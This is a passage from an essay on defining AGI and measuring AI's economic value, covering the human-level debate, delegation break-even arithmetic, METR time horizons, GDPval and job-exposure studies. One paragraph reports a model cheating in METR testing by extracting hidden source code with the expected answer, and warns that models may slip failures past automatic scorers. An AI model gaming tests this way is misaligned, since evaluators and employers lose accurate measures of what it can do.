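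They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns how well learning methods do on average over all possible problems. Suppose an unknown rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of four objects, and a learner sees the first three answers and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two of the 16 possible rules fit them, one with "yes" for the last object and one with "no." If all the rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time.

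In a world like that, experience would be useless even to specialists. Real problems have patterns. Food that was poisonous yesterday is usually poisonous today, and a learner that expects such regularities can do well on many tasks. The theorem shows that no learner is best at every conceivable problem, and Chollet was right to conclude that a test needs a limited range. But the theorem doesn't rule out one system learning all the work people do, or show that a specialist would do any of it better.

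Goldfeder and colleagues need another argument for that, based on resources. If a system has a fixed amount of energy, the share available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others. They concede that it can help when tasks have a common structure, but note that tasks can also interfere with each other. They cite AlphaFold, a program built to predict the shapes of proteins, as a success for specialization. Machine translation is evidence for the other side, because general language models succeeded where decades of specialized programs had fallen short.

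Goldfeder and colleagues would probably say that a general model succeeds through specialized parts inside it. That may be true of some models, but if they treat every success of a general system as hidden specialization, no result could count against their view. A customer who buys one product that translates, writes code and does the accounts doesn't much care how its developers divided it.

Some of their objections are about words. They call a definition of AGI inconsistent if it uses the human range of abilities, because that range isn't truly general. But a general store doesn't sell everything, and its name isn't a contradiction. They also reject OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," because it would require an ever-growing set of tests. They list this definition twice in their table, once wrongly crediting it to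 Google DeepMind researchers, and give a different reason for rejecting it each time.

In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to beat humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. Including tasks beyond human reach is an improvement, since a system would get no credit for them under a standard limited to human tasks. But half of the definition still depends on what humans can do, and the other half depends on what is useful, which they leave undefined. Testers would have to choose tasks before they could measure how quickly a system learns them.

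### Which humans, and which tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more precise complaint, that "human-level" doesn't refer to anything definite. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, a way to combine the scores, or how much time and computing power the machine may use. He replaces "A is an AGI" with

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

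where T is a set of tasks, μ is the weight of each task, Π is the scoring rule and B is the budget of resources. Without the last four, he argues, the claim is "not false but undefined."

One of his theorems is that the same system can be an AGI under one set of weights and fail under another. He proves this by putting all the weight on a task the system does well, and then on one it does badly. The proof is valid, but the same method could be used to prove that an excellent doctor is incompetent, by giving all the weight to juggling. The theorem shows that the weights matter in principle, but it doesn't show that reasonable people's weights would lead to different answers.

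Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task weights can take away a system's status as an AGI, but his proof works only if the change is larger than the failure rate the standard allows. A tiny change is enough only for a system already at that limit. If the standard allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, by weight, and the system fails on 1%, more than four percentage points of weight would have to move onto tasks it fails before it lost its status.

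His main point survives these problems, but it is a reason to complete the claim, not to drop it. "Tall" has no fixed meaning either until someone says whether they are talking about jockeys or basketball players. Burnell and colleagues specify their humans, and so does the population scale, which rates a question by the share of the world's people who could answer it. An employer can take the weights from its own records of how staff spend their time. Every standard leaves some choice of this kind to whoever uses it:

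| Standard | Question it answers | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | How well would an agent do in every computable environment, if simple ones count most? | The reference machine |
| Chollet | How efficiently does a system learn something new? | The range of tasks and the knowledge it may start with |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | How many of an educated adult's abilities does one system have? | The weights of the abilities |
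| Burnell and colleagues | Where would a system rank among adults on each ability? | The tests and the sample of people |
| OpenAI's definition | Can machines do most paid work better than people? | Which work counts, and how to measure it |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | How fast can a system learn to beat people at useful tasks? | What counts as useful |

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

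In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment article by four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has already met the human standard, and that this conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and put aside anthropocentric bias.

They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do," and then restate it as sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. They use clear cases to settle what is sufficient: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Duraisamy (2026), who largely welcomed the article, drew attention to its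 question of *which* human the machine has to match. No human would meet the standard if it required expertise in everything.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains what they leave out. A generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every subject, think as people do or surpass them. She also describes their three tiers of evidence:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
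2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all people.

Chen and colleagues say critics show an anthropocentric bias when they claim that intelligence requires a body, since we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio. But the philosopher Daniel Story points out that their own starting definition is about what humans can do, and he counts controlling one's movements among human cognitive abilities. The alien might be intelligent and still fail that definition. Chen and colleagues could reasonably choose to consider only abilities that don't involve movement,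 but critics who choose a wider range aren't necessarily biased. *Turing cycles* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

Other critics object that good results don't amount to intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the article's claim to functionalism, the theory that Block attacked. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence," and so broad that a mere imitation would satisfy it. He compares AI to stage magic. However good the tricks get, we know they aren't real magic because we know what kind of method produces them.

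A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there is anything that computers will never do because they only simulate intelligence. This is the question that matters for forecasting, because if there is no such task, a forecaster can accept Feser's whole argument without changing any of their predicted dates. To show that computers will never do a particular task, the argument needs a premise that the task requires real intelligence.

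The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the possibility that a machine might answer from a giant table of stored replies, much like Block's machine. He added that it isn't bias to consider where behavior comes from. We usually recognize fruit at a glance, but we would look harder if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people. Maudlin went further and said that no output alone could convince him that a machine was intelligent. He may be right about what intelligence is, but his view doesn't help predict what a machine will output.

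Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we know that language models work by predicting words. On this view, to establish that a machine was intelligent, we would need behavior that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. This test seems impossible to pass, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. The test would also have the odd result that people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. And knowing that a model predicts words doesn't tell us how it arrives at a particular prediction, such as whether it works out a sum by a general method or recalls the answer from memory.

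The most useful reply for a forecaster is about reliability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible ability in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores don't establish this. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. An editor could use that finding to identify cases where the models are likely to go wrong.

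Their evidence on mathematics is out of date. They wrote that AI's solutions to open problems mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. A Claude model has since settled the invariant subspace problem, a well-known question that had been open for decades, so obscurity can't explain every success. Their point about reliability has held up better, because the best models still make scattered mistakes on easy questions.

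Chen and colleagues would answer that employers want reliability, speed and profit from intelligence, but that these are not part of intelligence itself. Both sides could be right, since an employee can be brilliant but erratic and need someone to check his work.

Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) questioned how machines are compared with humans. One proposed judging a machine against a human with the same energy and memory, and likened the present method to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This proposal would compare efficiency fairly, but it doesn't reflect the choice employers face, because they can't hire a person with a data center's memory. Another asked what "it" refers to when people say "it is intelligent", since one model runs in many separate conversations at once. Burnell and colleagues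 suggest testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, which at least matches what customers buy.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took a claim much like the one in *Nature*, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of ability, psychological profiles and learning efficiency, and the economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Newer models might do better, and because he did the scoring alone, others might score the claim differently. Still, someone who reads that AGI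 has arrived and concludes that office jobs are about to disappear is using a result about task performance to answer an economic question.

### The Turing Trap

An accurate standard can still be a bad goal. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that machines that imitate people tend to replace them, and workers whose labor nobody needs lose their bargaining power to whoever owns the machines, whereas machines that help people do new things let workers keep some of that power. The trap is that researchers, executives and governments all have reasons to favor imitation too much. American taxes, for example, fall more heavily on wages than on capital.

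Brynjolfsson also thought imitation was too modest a goal. He imagined that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure but no modern medicine, because most progress since then has come from doing things nobody did at the time. Goldfeder and colleagues share this worry about copying people. But their own goal doesn't escape the trap, because a machine that can learn to beat people at everything could replace them even more thoroughly than one that only matches them.

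Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, criticize the convention that a problem counts as solved when a machine working alone beats the human baseline. Developers work toward the tests they have, so they neglect skills that matter only when working with people, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping a colleague learn. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much better people do with the machine. They would keep cheap solo tests for basic screening, use simulated partners during development, and save trials with real people for systems close to release.

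They cite some evidence that an AI's scores when working alone are a poor guide to how well it works with people. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. Zenan Chen and Jason Chan (2024) had people write with a language model. Non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when the model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the drafts for them.

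It is less clear whether better tests would change what companies build. Tests influence researchers, but a company that can save money by replacing people has a reason to do so whatever the tests measure. Trials with people are also slow and expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that simulated partners probably understate human fatigue, bias and variety.

A team score cannot replace the AI's solo score in a forecast. Suppose that an agency's translators get 95% of sentences right when they work with an AI. The agency has good reason to keep them if the AI gets 80% right alone, but if it also gets 95% right alone, the translators add nothing to the score.

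## Measuring the task itself

The translation agency needs to compare costs as well as scores. If the AI gets as many sentences right as the translators but costs more to run and check, the agency should keep the translators. Whether the AI understands French as they do matters here only as a clue to which sentences it will get wrong.

### Human-level at what price

People who predict "human-level AI" often leave out the price. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguished a machine that can do what people do, whatever the cost, from one that can do it for what a person costs. She thought the expensive kind could arrive years earlier and would matter much less to the economy. Suppose a system does a bookkeeper's work perfectly but uses $2,000 worth of computing a day. No firm would choose it over a bookkeeper who costs $250 a day. If the price of computing halved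 every year, the system would take three years to match her cost.

Grace also thought that "human-level" wrongly suggests that AI and people would be evenly matched. An AI's skills improve at different rates, so by the time it acquires the last human skill, it will be far better than people at many others. An AI with every human skill in 2015 would already have been superhuman at arithmetic. AI becomes human-level only when it acquires that last skill, but the date that matters to a bookkeeper is when software can do the books for less than she charges.

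### When delegation pays

Suppose a person does a task for H = $100. A machine attempts it for c = $5, and someone checks the result for v = $25. If the machine has failed, a person does the task from scratch for $100. When the machine's success rate is p, the expected cost of trying it first is

c + v + (1 − p)H = 30 + (1 − p) × 100.

This is less than $100 when p is above (c + v)/H, which is 30%, so a machine that fails two times out of three can still save a little money.

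That result assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose instead that 10% of failures slip through, and that each of these costs $1,000 in refunds and repairs. The expected cost is now

30 + (1 − p)(0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 30 + (1 − p) × 190,

and the machine has to succeed about 63% of the time to break even. The other rows of the table each change one thing about this case.

| Case | Break-even success rate |
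|---|---|
| 10% of failures slip through, at $1,000 each | 63% |
| The checker catches every failure | 30% |
| The machine is free | 61% |
| Checking costs $5 instead of $25 | 53% |
| Only 5% of failures slip through | 52% |
| Each missed failure costs $10,000 | 94% |
| Nobody checks, and every failure costs $1,000 | 91% |

Making the machine free barely helps, because it cost only $5. Cheaper or more careful checking helps much more. Skipping the check saves $25 a task, but it is the cheapest choice only if the machine succeeds at least about 97% of the time.

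These figures also assume that the person never makes a mistake, so they understate the cost of her work. If 2% of her finished jobs cause $1,000 of damage each, her real cost is $120 a job, and the break-even rate in the table's first row falls from 63% to about 57%. An employer who counts only the machine's mistakes may keep paying people for work that the machine would do more cheaply.

The formula has no term for how the machine thinks, but that can still affect two of its numbers, the success rate and the share of failures that go unnoticed. A checker who has spent years correcting junior colleagues knows where they go wrong, but she may miss a mistake that no junior colleague would make.

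A firm can often buy a higher success rate, but *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the firm should stop when the next gain costs more than the labor it saves. In the table's first case, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% saves about $17 a task. If the data and computing for that improvement cost more than $17 a task, the firm saves money by having a person handle the remaining failures. The paper concludes that partial automation is often permanently the cheapest option, even where full automation is possible.

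They applied this reasoning to tasks that computer vision could take over, such as inspecting products. For individual firms, automation made economic sense for only about 11% of these tasks, measured by pay. The share rose sharply when many firms could use the same system, because the fixed costs were spread over more tasks. A system that costs $1 million to develop adds $100 to the cost of each task if it does 10,000 of them, but only 10 cents if it does ten million.

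### Time horizons

To use the formula, an employer needs an estimate of p. The best-known measure for software work is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and a program scores the results.

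For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

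*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope (β) of about 0.6. With that slope, an AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. If the curve still held at 99%, its 99% horizon would be three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ideally, an employer should use the horizon at its own break-even rate, which ranges from 30% to 94% in the table above.

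A ten-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like new hires, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do what an experienced employee does in ten hours. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that the length of a task is also different from the share of a worker's week that such tasks take up.

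A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. GPT-5 could never complete much more than two-thirds of these tasks, however often it tried, but an employer who learned which third it always got right could hand over those tasks with confidence.

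Kwa and colleagues found that METR's horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that they now double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### How firm the horizons are

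Human times are less exact than they look on a chart. METR usually has about four people attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier set and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that such estimates are more common for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

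Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. If two people finish in two hours and two others give up after six, the task still counts as two hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that counting such failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because people who already know a project would finish its tasks sooner.

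The curve can also mislead when there are few tasks of a given length. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew large conclusions from only 14 tasks. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve. In March 2026, METR reported that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

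Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could make an AI appear to leap ahead in the 2-to-30-minute range.

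The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. A plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, he could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the growth rate.

Cheating by models is a newer difficulty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the estimated horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. A capable model may learn to get failures past an automatic scorer, as with other checkers.

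### Work that people sell

Most office work has no program that can score it. For GDPval, published in September 2025, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into test tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

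Counting ties as wins makes the score easy to misread. A model whose work was always exactly as good as the professionals' would score 100%, not 50%. The comparisons also don't show whether the losing work was a little worse or unusable, which an employer needs to know.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much an employer would save by delegating tasks to AI. An average task cost about $361 when a person did it, and having an expert review the AI's version cost about $86. Running GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than paying a person, but its work was rated as good as or better than the person's only about 39% of the time. After paying for the reviews, and for people to redo the work that fell short, an employer would have saved only about 15%.

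The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete projects. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architectural plans, animations and small video games. Half had taken a person more than about 11 hours. The agents received the same briefs and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned less than $2,000 of the roughly $144,000 they were worth, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones.

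Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% figure is no longer a good guide to what they can do. Engineers can also fix some of the failures, such as files that wouldn't open, without making a model much smarter, though a client would still have rejected that work.

### Workers grade thousands of answers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered far more kinds of work. They started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of what each occupation involves, and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks. For each example, five of 41 language models each wrote an answer, and someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated all five without being told that the answers came from AI.

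The raters judged how a manager would view each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than that. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which score counts as success. In the delegation example, a machine that succeeds 60% of the time saves $30 a task if the checker catches every failure, but loses $6 a task if the checker misses 10%.

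Mertens and colleagues wanted to know how automation will arrive. In what they call a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, within a short time. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at short and long tasks alike. They found a rising tide. Their curve for usable answers is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀(t),

with t in minutes. It gives a success rate of 68% for a ten-minute task and 55% for one a hundred times as long. The best models went from about 60% on 90-minute tasks in the spring of 2024 to above 70% by the summer of 2025.

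A time horizon is not very informative when the curve is this flat. By the same equation, the 50% horizon would be about 100 hours and the 80% horizon less than three seconds, far shorter than any task in the study. A slight rise in a flat curve also lengthens the horizon greatly, which helps explain why Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of only 2.7 months. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is less dramatic but more useful to an employer.

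If the trend continues, they project that by 2030 the best models will produce usable answers to most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast. But the newest models in their data date from August 2025, so the projection doesn't reflect later releases.

The design probably makes the models look better than they would in an office. Every example contained all the information needed to complete it, while real employees often have to find the right file or ask a colleague. No answer could be longer than 700 words, and nobody had to act on an answer and discover an error later. The list also includes only the parts of a job that a language model could help with. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, 69%, but that figure doesn't measure whether a model can do physical repairs.

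### Why the measures disagree

These results come from models of about the same age, yet they range from 2.5% to over 70%.

| Measure | What the AI has to produce | What counts as success | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A solution to a self-contained software task | A program accepts it | GPT-5: 50% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GDPval | A piece of professional work | An expert finds it at least as good as a person's | Claude Opus 4.1: 47.6% |
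| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it | Manus: 2.5% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Up to 700 words of text | A manager would use it without edits | Best models: over 70% on 90-minute tasks |

Much of the gap comes from how many parts of a project have to be right. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A freelance client may reject an animation because of one bad scene, but in GDPval a flawed report can still win if the professional's report has worse flaws.

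The kind of work matters too. METR chose tasks with definite answers so that a program could score them, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. Mertens and colleagues estimate that success falls about four times as steeply with task length in METR's data as in theirs. They tested whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own time estimates could explain the difference, and concluded that both explanations were unlikely. They think the main reason may be that a long software task is often a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the rest, whereas many office tasks have more than one good answer.

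Companies have begun to measure how well AI does their own work. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. In October 2026 they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on OpenAI's own work, far shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a week on METR's test tasks.

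In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from these figures and similar ones from Google that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, he puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes, compared with 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of METR's chart. He is right that a horizon on tidy test tasks is a poor estimate of p for a working laboratory. But his comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because he inferred the longer horizon from a general index of AI ability, and horizons at 80% are very sensitive to the slope of the curve. He also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

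Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the delegation example with some missed failures, the company should hand over the monitoring and keep the coding. The machine can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than almost any employee earns daily.

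Success rates are lowest where a task depends on judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With a success rate of zero, trying the machine first raises the cost of a $100 task to $130, even if the checker catches every failure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

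### What the people are there for

All of these measures still use people, but they don't require a machine to think like one. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, much as James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers knew what a horse could do. Human time is a less reliable unit, though, since tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. It also can't be applied to tasks that no person has completed, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

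GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, and Mertens and colleagues all use human graders. Graders can show anthropocentric bias by marking down work that seems unlike a person's, which is a good reason to hide whether a person or an AI did it. But their preferences aren't always a bias. If a client wants an animation that makes children laugh, human taste is the right standard, and the client can apply it without knowing how the animator thinks.

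Wages also affect how often a machine must succeed to save money. In a country where wages are a fifth as high as in the original example, the person costs $20 and the check costs $5, but the machine still costs $5. Even if the checker catches every failure, the machine has to succeed 50% of the time to break even, instead of 30%. A machine that succeeds 40% of the time would save money in the richer country but lose money in the poorer one.

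## From automated tasks to automated jobs

A machine that does one task more cheaply than a person doesn't necessarily let the employer do without that person. A school secretary answers the phone, files absence notes, orders paper and notices when a child in the corridor has been crying. If software files the notes, she has a little more time, but the school still needs her for the other tasks. To do without her, the school would need either a machine that covers everything she does or a way of running the office that no longer requires all of it.

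Range is a reasonable human standard for a machine that takes over a whole job, because employers designed jobs with people in mind. A person can do a dozen unrelated things passably in one day, so a job can include that many. The machine therefore needs nearly as much range as a person, though it doesn't have to do any of those things the way a person does.

### What forecasters thought machines needed

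Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, decide which tasks machines can do, and add up the results for each occupation. Their totals have varied widely, partly because they started from different ideas about what a machine needs to do a task.

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane assumed that a computer needs explicit rules, as Levy and Murnane did a year later in their remark about left turns. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive customer service, and to help people with non-routine mental work, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and persuasion. This fitted the computers of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recount that American work shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly within occupations, so many people kept their job titles while doing different work. But machines can now do the non-routine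 mental work too. Language models persuade people better than champion debaters do, although nobody programmed them with rules for persuasion.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne no longer assumed that a task had to follow explicit rules to be automated, because programs had begun to learn from data. They saw three remaining bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much each one requires dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar abilities. They concluded that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

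The bottlenecks are human faculties, and Frey and Osborne treated each as probably necessary for the jobs in which people use it. They counted a job as hard to automate if people need originality to do it, whether or not a machine could get acceptable results another way. They therefore gave writers a 4% chance of automation, graphic designers 8% and accountants 94%. The United States still has more than a million accountants, while *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand on online freelance platforms for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Frey and Osborne were forecasting what would become technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs, and freelance platforms are a small part of the market for writing. Even so, their forecast seems to have been wrong about which work would be affected first.

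In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey of individual workers' tasks to estimate that about 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries were at high risk of automation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives the range of such estimates as 9% to 14%.

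The drop from 47% to 9% mostly reflects a different view of what jobs contain. Arntz and her colleagues took their starting judgments of what machines can do from Frey and Osborne, so if those judgments were wrong about creative work, the 9% estimate contains the same mistake.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) assessed language models by their results instead of their faculties. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both judged which tasks met this standard. The researchers found that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

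This question can be answered without assuming anything about how the machine works. But "exposed" describes both a worker who gets twice as much done and a worker whose employer lets her go. The share of a job's tasks that are exposed can also differ greatly from the share of working time they take up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate that 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including writing treatment plans and keeping records, but these take up only 16% of her working time. When they reweighted all occupations by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed.

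Exposure scores have predicted fairly well where people use AI, but they have been less reliable at predicting changes in employment, at least in data up to 2025. In the United States, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to others, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1% in Denmark. Danish and American workers had access to much the same models, so the difference must have come largely from something other than the models' capabilities.

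### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made us extremely good at both, and we find them easy. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we are still bad at it, so machines can match us at it more easily.

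Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned the paradox into a forecast. He had three language models score about 19,000 tasks on four factors:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task, as a sign that the skill evolved recently
- how much data exists to train an AI on it
- how much it depends on tacit knowledge, the kind people can't easily put into words
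- how large an advantage the human brain still has over neural networks.

Each occupation's score is the average of the four, with core tasks counting double. Management, science and engineering are the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Online merchants and graphic designers rank near the top, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but negatively with Frey and Osborne's.

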